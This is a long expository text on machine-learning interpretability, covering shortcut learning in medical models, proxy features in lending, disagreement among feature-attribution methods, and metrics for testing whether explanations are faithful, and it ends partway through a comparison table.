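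Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

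Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the small markers that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Pasting anything into an X-ray produces an unusual image, which might itself change the output, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

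The researchers also considered more innocent explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

Testing at a second hospital is useful but does not rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, at new hospitals too. A model that relies on such features could therefore pass the external test.

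A team can also look for a suspected shortcut in the data before training its main model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses models that detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether that property alone separates positive from negative images. A single property was enough in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

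### Asthma and the purpose of the model

Sometimes a team cannot classify a surprising feature until it has decided how the model will be used. In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

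Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected it. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. AUC here is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.

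The asthma effect reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for every normal reading.

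An ordinary accuracy test cannot expose the asthma problem, because the test patients received the same special care as the training patients. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under present care, so it would treat the asthma pattern as a real finding. For a hospital deciding whom to admit, the same pattern is a shortcut that will fail as soon as the hospital acts on it.

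### Proxies and what happens after removal

A proxy is a permitted feature that stands in for one the model should not use. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the student loan lender Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). The office alleged that variables such as the "Cohort Default Rate" in Earnest's automated lending model had led to disparate outcomes. According to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), this variable is the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges, and the alleged harm fell on Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants. Earnest agreed to stop using the variable. Because the case was settled, these remain allegations.

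Like the flagged postcode, a college's default rate describes the people around an applicant, who may share the applicant's ethnicity as well as their risk of default.

Deleting a proxy and retraining may not remove its effect, because the model may get the same information from another feature. Suppose the lender deletes the postcode but keeps a column for the nearest branch. One branch is nearest for nine in ten applicants from flagged postcodes and one in ten of the others. If the retrained model uses that branch in place of the postcode, it declines 90 per cent of applicants with missed payments from flagged postcodes and 10 per cent of those from elsewhere, compared with 100 and 0 per cent before. Most of the difference in treatment remains, even though the postcode's attribution is now zero.

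The lender should therefore keep the postcodes for testing after it has removed them from the model's inputs. It can compare decisions by postcode before and after retraining. It can also train a small model to predict the postcode from the remaining features. If the small model predicts it well, the information is still available to the lending model. Deleting every related column would be more thorough but may reduce accuracy, because those columns may also carry legitimate information.

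Because their model is a sum of separate terms, Caruana and colleagues can also keep asthma in the data during training and then delete its curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. If they removed the asthma column and retrained instead, the curves for correlated features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease could change, because those features might take over part of the effect.

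Editing also has side effects. Deleting the two postcode terms from the loan model leaves 10 + 10L + 30M, which never exceeds 50, so the lender would approve everyone until it lowered the threshold. Caruana and colleagues avoid this kind of shift by centring each curve on zero before adding it to the model.

### Why a low score does not clear a feature

Features that carry the same information can share the credit for it. Suppose five columns in the lender's data, such as postcode, district and nearest branch, always agree on whether an applicant is in the flagged area. Training might spread the postcode's weight evenly over them, so that each adds 4 points for an applicant in that area, and another 4 if the applicant has missed payments. For the applicant who scores 90, the five columns together account for 30 points, but each has a Shapley value of 6 and so ranks below low income, at 10.

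Permutation importance is even more misleading here. Scrambling one of the five columns changes a score by at most 8 points, which never moves anyone across the threshold of 60. The model's reliance on each column is therefore 1, the value for a column it does not use. Scrambling the five together, which keeps their values consistent with one another, gives a reliance of 2, the same as for the original postcode. Teams should look for groups of correlated features and score each group as a unit.

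A rare feature can also decide a few cases but barely affect a global average. If the loan model added 60 points for a code that appears on one application in 10,000, everyone with that code would score at least 70 and the model would decline them all. The code's average contribution across all applicants would be only 0.006 points.

Global and local scores can also differ in real models. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The most predictive features overall were counts of recent visits, but for one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. The researchers recommend ranking features by a mixture of measures, including the largest contribution a feature makes for any single patient. That measure would put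 the rare code in the loan example near the top.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, the researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

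To check that a model relied on the planted feature, they added the feature to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured how many the model then assigned to the planted class. They called a model "spurious" if this share was above 85 per cent, and "normal" if it was below 10 per cent for every planted feature.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal heatmap for a spurious model would highlight only the planted feature. On hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, so a reviewer who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

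False alarms were common. When the researchers added the tag to hand X-rays and explained the normal models' predictions, the heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the tag-only ideal, although these models ignored the tag. For dog photographs explained with plain gradients, the normal models scored higher than the spurious ones (0.76 versus 0.71). A bright spot on a heatmap is therefore a reason to alter the image and rerun the model, but it isn't enough evidence by itself that the model relies on that spot.

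Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who sees no tagged images, by comparing heatmaps from models with and without the shortcut on clean hand X-rays. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the reviewer, although their rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ for three of the methods. But a reviewer usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and an odd heatmap of a hand doesn't show that the cause is a tag missing from the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some explanation methods, but it also compares models with and without the shortcut.

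Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for the spurious models were as follows.

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
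| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only participants who had been warned and were shown TCAV scores tended to reject the model. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the tester has defined with example images, so it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

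Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag without suspecting it, but conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, it appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures, and the researchers were looking at explanations for the class "horse". Adebayo and colleagues say that an attribution can confirm a shortcut only if the input contains the shortcut and the explanation is for the class linked to it. Reviewers should therefore draw examples from every class and every data source. The experts' initial list of suspected shortcuts also helps, because a visible shortcut is much easier to confirm than to discover. If the review finds nothing, the team can report which shortcuts it tested for, but it cannot say that the model has none.

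## Why importance methods disagree and can mislead

Different methods often rank features differently, so a review of a model's most important features depends on the method used. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often seen the methods disagree. The 84 per cent is a share of the people interviewed, so it does not measure how many explanations conflict.

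### Measures of agreement

The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a formula and SHAP returns shares of a total. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six measures that ignore the size of the numbers. Four of them use each method's top k features:

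- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k that both lists contain.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same sign.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two compare rankings over any set of features the user selects. *Rank correlation* runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

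Even a single method can score badly on these measures, because Shapley values depend on the reference input. The table shows the Shapley values for the loan applicant who scores 90, using three different people the model approved as the reference input.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | L | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features at 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Missed payments only | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
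| Flagged postcode only | 30 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The top two features are M and Z in the first row, and Z and L in the second. Feature agreement and sign agreement between these rows are therefore ½, rank agreement is 0, pairwise rank agreement is ⅓ and rank correlation is −0.5.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used COMPAS records for 4,937 defendants (7 features), 1,000 German credit applications (20 features), news sentences and photographs. The models included logistic regression, tree ensembles and neural networks. They ran the sampling methods either until more samples barely changed the output or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

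For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data and stronger still on text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of a news sentence's top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

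On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This is probably because only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by the feature's value or its distance from a reference.

Some of the higher agreement figures are less impressive than they look. On COMPAS, the researchers compared the top 5 of only 7 features, and two random lists of 5 would share 71 per cent of their features on average.

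More recent work has found similar conflicts. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used SHAP and LIME to explain a credit model with 17 input columns. The two methods shared 8 of their top 10 features, where chance would give about 6, but only one of their top 3. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The different samples may explain part of the gap, since the SHAP ranking covered 100 applicants and the LIME ranking covered 50. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on credit and weather data and reports that the methods sometimes disagree even about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

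### Noise, interactions and different models

Two runs of the same method can also give different results, because many methods rely on random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs on diabetes data gave the same top three features in 77.0 per cent of comparisons with marginal SHAP values and 83.9 per cent with conditional ones. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical features into five or more bins changed LIME's attributions no more than rerunning LIME on the same data did. A team should therefore rerun each method a few times before looking for other reasons why two methods differ.

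*GRANITE* (2026) attributes the remaining disagreement to how methods divide interactions between features and how they treat correlated features. It proposes splitting the data into regions where these effects are small. In the loan model, the interaction between missed payments and postcode disappears if the lender separates applicants by M. Those with missed payments score 40 + 10L + 40Z, and the others score 10 + 10L + 20Z. Within either group, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all agree if the reference is the group's member with L = Z = 0. The lender must then report two explanations instead of one, but neither hides the interaction.

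Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares explanations across models that interpret street scenes about equally well. On a scale where 1 means all the feature rankings match, agreement averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for another. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own model.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot establish

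In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that it is not safe in general to infer from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would raise the score, or from a zero attribution that the feature has no effect. People often make these inferences. For example, the paper cites a study of cancer drug trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

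Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Complete* again means the attributions sum to the change in the output, here measured from the average output over the baseline. *Linear* means if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

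Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves by up to δ in either direction while the others stay fixed. The user has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and must choose between them from the attribution alone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond this neighbourhood, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that range but outside the neighbourhood.
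2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For either candidate answer, it contains every model that behaves in that way throughout the neighbourhood, whatever the values of the other features, and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this if the candidate behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

Then, for any rule the user might apply to the attribution,

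specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first answer, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each taken for the model in the class where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives a sum of ½ + ½ = 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher sum.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. For example, suppose a risk score depends only on loan size, the reference is a loan of $10,000, and the applicant wants $20,000. In model A, the score rises steadily from 30 to 50 over this range and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 30 to 70 at $15,000, then falls to 50 at $20,000 and keeps falling. Any complete method attributes 20 points to loan size in both models. But asking for slightly less money would lower the applicant's score in model A and raise it in model B.

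The theorem concerns what a user can infer from one complete and linear method. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can reliably tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models or to the loan model with its three yes/no features. A user who knows more about the model than its attribution may also do better.

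The theorem is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

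Running the model on altered inputs can answer the same questions. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than one unit per unit of input, and an auditor wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. The auditor tries random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the output changes. This test never gives a false positive, and by the researchers' formula it detects a real effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, or 92 per cent after five. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several features can change together. For ten features, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which auditors may not have.

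### When the audited company supplies the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also deliberately build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, many of which do not resemble any real person. If the model discriminates on realistic inputs but gives harmless outputs on the artificial ones, the explanation mostly reflects the harmless outputs. Using data on criminal justice and lending, the researchers built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender and obtained innocuous explanations for them.

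A company may be able to hide a feature's influence without a deceptive model. The third reference applicant in the table above also has a flagged postcode, so comparing against that applicant gives the postcode an attribution of zero. A lender could choose this comparison to keep the postcode out of a letter, and every number in the letter would still be correct.

A bank that has refused a loan benefits from an explanation that the customer cannot contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish such adversarial situations from debugging or scientific research, where everyone wants the explanation to be informative. They argue that testing the explanation helps little, because at best it shows that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner would usually do better to test the decisions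 directly.

This seems right for auditors who can run the model or obtain its past decisions. The models Slack and colleagues built still discriminated on realistic data, so comparing actual decisions across groups could reveal the discrimination. Auditors can also change one feature in an applicant's record and run the model again, but the altered record has to be realistic, or a deceptive model could treat it as it treats LIME's artificial inputs. If an auditor receives only explanations, the company should at least disclose the method, reference and settings, and should not be free to choose them case by case.

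### Averaging, training for agreement and choosing by question

One response to disagreement is to average the methods' results. *MESD* (2026) rescales each method's attributions to a common size and takes a weighted average, citing earlier work in which such combinations improved consistency and resistance to manipulation. Averaging several runs of one method reduces random noise, but averaging methods that measure different things can produce a number with no clear meaning. For the applicant who scores 90, Shapley values give missed payments 40 points, and a narrow LIME fit gives them 50, which is how far the score falls when they are removed. The average, 45, is not the effect of removing missed payments, and the averages for all three features sum to 90, not the 80 points to be explained.

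Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP and LIME in their own system but concluded that the combined ranking was "not the consensus of anything". They suggest reporting the features that both methods select, without ranking them. Averaging can also hide a conflict. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines explanations of several models, gives an example in which small attributions with opposite signs shrink towards zero, so the feature appears unimportant.

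In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) instead change the model, by adding a training penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On another dataset, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

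The researchers note that the penalty may make the model more like a linear one, and that agreement does not by itself make a model more interpretable. Similarly, if the interaction were deleted from the loan model, the methods would agree on 10, 30 and 20 points with the all-zero reference, but they would be explaining a different model. Training for agreement may suit a team that is still building its model and can accept a simpler one, but a team cannot use it to choose between explanations of an existing model.

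In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, participants mostly chose between conflicting explanations based on the method's reputation or their own intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them, and only 2 suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. A reviewer who chooses by intuition will favour plausible explanations and may reject the one that shows the model relying on a shortcut.

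Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes little sense, because they rest on different assumptions. A team can still ask which one fits its question, and it should write that question down before seeing the results. For the loan model, four reasonable questions each need a different calculation.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
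| Would the applicant who scores 90 get the loan without missed payments? | Run the model with M = 0 | Yes, the score would be 40 |
| Why does she score 50 points more than an approved customer with only missed payments? | Shapley values with that customer as the reference | 40 points from the postcode, 10 from low income |
| Can the postcode change a decision? | Run every combination of L and M with both values of Z | Yes, if the applicant has missed payments |
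| Does the model's accuracy depend on the postcode? | Permutation importance on labelled data | Yes, with a reliance of 2 in the population used earlier |

Two methods may still disagree when they address the same question with the same reference. The team can then test both explanations against the model's behaviour, although measures of faithfulness also sometimes disagree.

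## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

An attribution implies how the model's output should change when the input changes. If missed payments account for 40 of an applicant's points, removing them should lower the score by about 40. A tester can remove them, run the model again and compare the actual fall with the predicted one. This comparison doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation looks.

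The metrics below all work this way, but they remove different features, substitute different values and reward different responses. These differences matter a lot for the loan applicant who scores 90. One explanation of her score uses Shapley values, which are 10 for low income (L), 40 for missed payments (M) and 30 for postcode (Z). Another uses *single-removal scores*, which measure how far the score falls when one feature is set to 0 and the others stay the same. These are 10 for L, 50 for M and 40 for Z.

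### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for heatmaps of images. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Remove them in that order, a batch at a time, and run the model after each batch.
3. Plot the probability of the originally predicted class against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

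If the heatmap is right, the evidence disappears early, so the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an image without detail and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

For the loan applicant, removing M, then Z, then L takes the score from 90 to 40, 20 and 10. The area under this curve is (90/2 + 40 + 20 + 10/2) / 3, or 36.7. The opposite order gives 56.7, and the average over all six orders is 45.6. Both explanations above rank the features M, Z, L, so both get 36.7. Deletion and insertion results depend only on the ranking, so they would be the same if every number in an attribution were twice as large as it should be.

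The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that removal can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch restored to a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore begin insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

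*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion gave better scores to sharp heatmaps and insertion to spread-out ones. The researchers think this explains why RISE does well on insertion and their own method does well on deletion. They prefer deletion because it starts from the real image and so tests the model on inputs closer to that image. The argument is reasonable, but deletion is also the test on which their method scores best.

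### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For models that classify text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two metrics for a *rationale*, the set of words that an explanation picks out as the evidence. If p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted for the text x, and R is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

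A high comprehensiveness score means the prediction depended on the rationale. A low sufficiency score means the rationale is nearly enough to produce the prediction by itself. DeYoung and colleagues test an attribution by taking its highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words as rationales and averaging the results.

If we use the loan score instead of the probability, the rationale "missed payments and postcode" has a comprehensiveness of 90 − 20 = 70 and a sufficiency of 90 − 80 = 10, both good. The rationale "missed payments" gets 50 on both, which is good for comprehensiveness but poor for sufficiency. The two metrics distinguish the two possible meanings of "declined because of missed payments".

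The size of either metric depends on the model and the texts, so a value means little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues compare each explanation method with a random ranking of the words. These are their results for a model that judges whether film reviews are positive:

| Ranking of words | Agreement with words marked by people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
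|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with the words that people had marked, but removing the words LIME picked affected the model more. On a second task, checking claims against source texts, attention was hardly better than chance. Its comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words and 0.212 for LIME, and its sufficiency was identical to that of random words. LIME may have an advantage in these tests because, like them, it works by deleting words.

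### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that checks the size of each attribution as well as the ranking:

infidelity = average of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here f is the model, x is the input, and I is a change subtracted from the input. The attribution φ assigns each feature a predicted fall in the output per unit subtracted. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding the results gives I·φ, the predicted total fall. The metric is the mean squared error of that prediction, averaged over changes the tester chooses, and a perfect score is 0.

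In the loan example, removing a feature changes it from 1 to 0, so the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by single-removal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Z | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| L and M | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| L and Z | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| M and Z | 70 | 70 | 90 |
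| L, M and Z | 80 | 80 | 100 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have errors of 0, 10 and 10, so their infidelity is 200/3, or 66.7. The single-removal scores have an infidelity of 0. If the tester removes all three features together, the infidelity is 0 for the Shapley values and 20² = 400 for the single-removal scores. If the tester removes pairs, it is 66.7 for the Shapley values and 133.3 for the single-removal scores. No three numbers could match every row, because removing either M or Z loses the 20 points that arise from them together, and removing both loses those points only once.

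Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Single-removal scores minimise infidelity when the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient does when the changes are very small, and Shapley values do when the tester weights sets of features as KernelSHAP does. If the tester only removes all the features at once, any attribution with the right total has an infidelity of 0. An explanation that gave all 80 points to low income would therefore get a perfect score, although income never affects the lender's decisions.

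The tester's choice of changes therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. Infidelity is still useful when there is a reason for that choice. For example, a lender that wants to tell applicants what would happen if one entry in their record were different should test single removals. The Shapley values would rightly score worse on that test.

### A comparison on tabular data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) show the same effect on real data in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and *feature ablation* to three types of model on 32 datasets. Feature ablation is another name for single removal, and here they replaced the removed feature with its average.

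The researchers used two faithfulness metrics. The *Faithfulness Estimate* measures how well the attributions match the changes in the model's output when features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 1 the best. *Selectivity* is a version of the deletion test, scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The researchers grouped their results by the models' F1-score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases. The averages below are for the largest group, with F1-scores of 70 to 75 per cent, and cover cases that all three models classified correctly.

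| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.488 |

The other groups were similar. For correctly classified cases, the average Faithfulness Estimate ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. The average Selectivity scores for the three methods were never more than 0.05 apart within a group. Ablation therefore appears far better than the other two methods on Faithfulness Estimate but almost the same on Selectivity.

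Pereira and colleagues attribute ablation's high scores to its similarity to the metric, since both alter features and record the change in output. They consider Selectivity a fairer way to compare ablation with the other two methods.

LIME's poor results may be due more to its settings than to the method. The researchers gave it a very narrow neighbourhood, which they suggest may not capture enough of the model's behaviour. They also allowed LIME and KernelSHAP only 200 altered samples per explanation, which is too few to reliably estimate a formula with more than 200 coefficients. The datasets had 93 features on average, and one had 1,776.

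### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing features can produce an *off-distribution input*, one unlike those in the model's training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels painted grey. If the model's confidence falls, the painted-over pixels may have held the evidence, or the model may behave unpredictably on pictures with grey holes. Comparing the explanation with a random ranking only partly solves this, because removing pixels at random leaves scattered specks, while removing them in the order given by a heatmap usually leaves solid holes, and the model may react differently to each.

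In tabular data, correlated features cause the problem. In the town where missed payments and flagged postcodes always occur together, removing only the postcode lowers the applicant's score by 40 points in the loan model but doesn't change it in the second model, which ignores postcodes. The town's data has no applicants with missed payments and an unflagged postcode, so a trained model's score for one could be an accident of training. An auditor checking whether the model uses the postcode still needs this test, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what information supports the model's predictions for real applicants.

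One fix is to draw the substitute from similar real people, as conditional Shapley values do. But everyone in this town with missed payments has a flagged postcode, so the substitute postcode would always be flagged too, and postcode would appear not to matter.

Developers can also train a model to handle missing information from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) describe one such language model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It learns to reconstruct text in which random words have been replaced by a mask. Because it has learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position", a tester can remove words by masking them without creating an unfamiliar kind of input. The researchers report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to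 16 times as much computation. A team testing somebody else's finished model cannot use this approach.

### Removing features and retraining

A more general repair is to train a new model on the altered data, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

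1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test data.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10 per cent, with a constant value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with larger shares of pixels, and compare the results with those for pixels removed at random.

If the attribution found the important pixels, accuracy should fall much more than it does when pixels are removed at random. The reverse test, *keep and retrain*, leaves only the highest-ranked pixels, and a new model should still be able to learn from them.

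Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of method and share of pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) covered eight methods and five shares with three repeats, which required 120 trained models. This was feasible for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, but not for the much larger ImageNet.

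Some well-known methods do badly on ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), also on CIFAR-10, removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70 per cent of them were gone. The researchers also found that smoothing their own method's heatmaps improved its ROAR result. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new model can probably fill in scattered gaps from the surroundings but not a large hole. ROAR may therefore give a heatmap a poor score for being scattered, even if the original model relied on exactly those pixels.

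Redundant features cause the same problem in tabular data. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features carry identical information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Suppose the lender in the town above deletes the postcode from every record and retrains the model. The new model can use missed payments to make the same decisions, so accuracy stays the same and the postcode appears unimportant. Yet in the original model, changing the applicant's postcode lowers her score by 40 points.

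*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. This is useful to a researcher comparing attribution methods in general, or a developer deciding which data to collect. It is poor evidence about the model that refused a particular applicant, because the final measurement doesn't include that model.

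### Why metrics rank explanations differently

Shanklin and colleagues use three choices to describe metrics that test a fixed model: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published metrics in this form. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input. The table lists the three choices for the metrics covered so far and for *faithfulness correlation*, which works like infidelity but uses a correlation instead of a squared error.

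| Metric | Altered inputs | Response that favours the explanation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any changes the tester chooses | The score falls by the predicted amount | Average |
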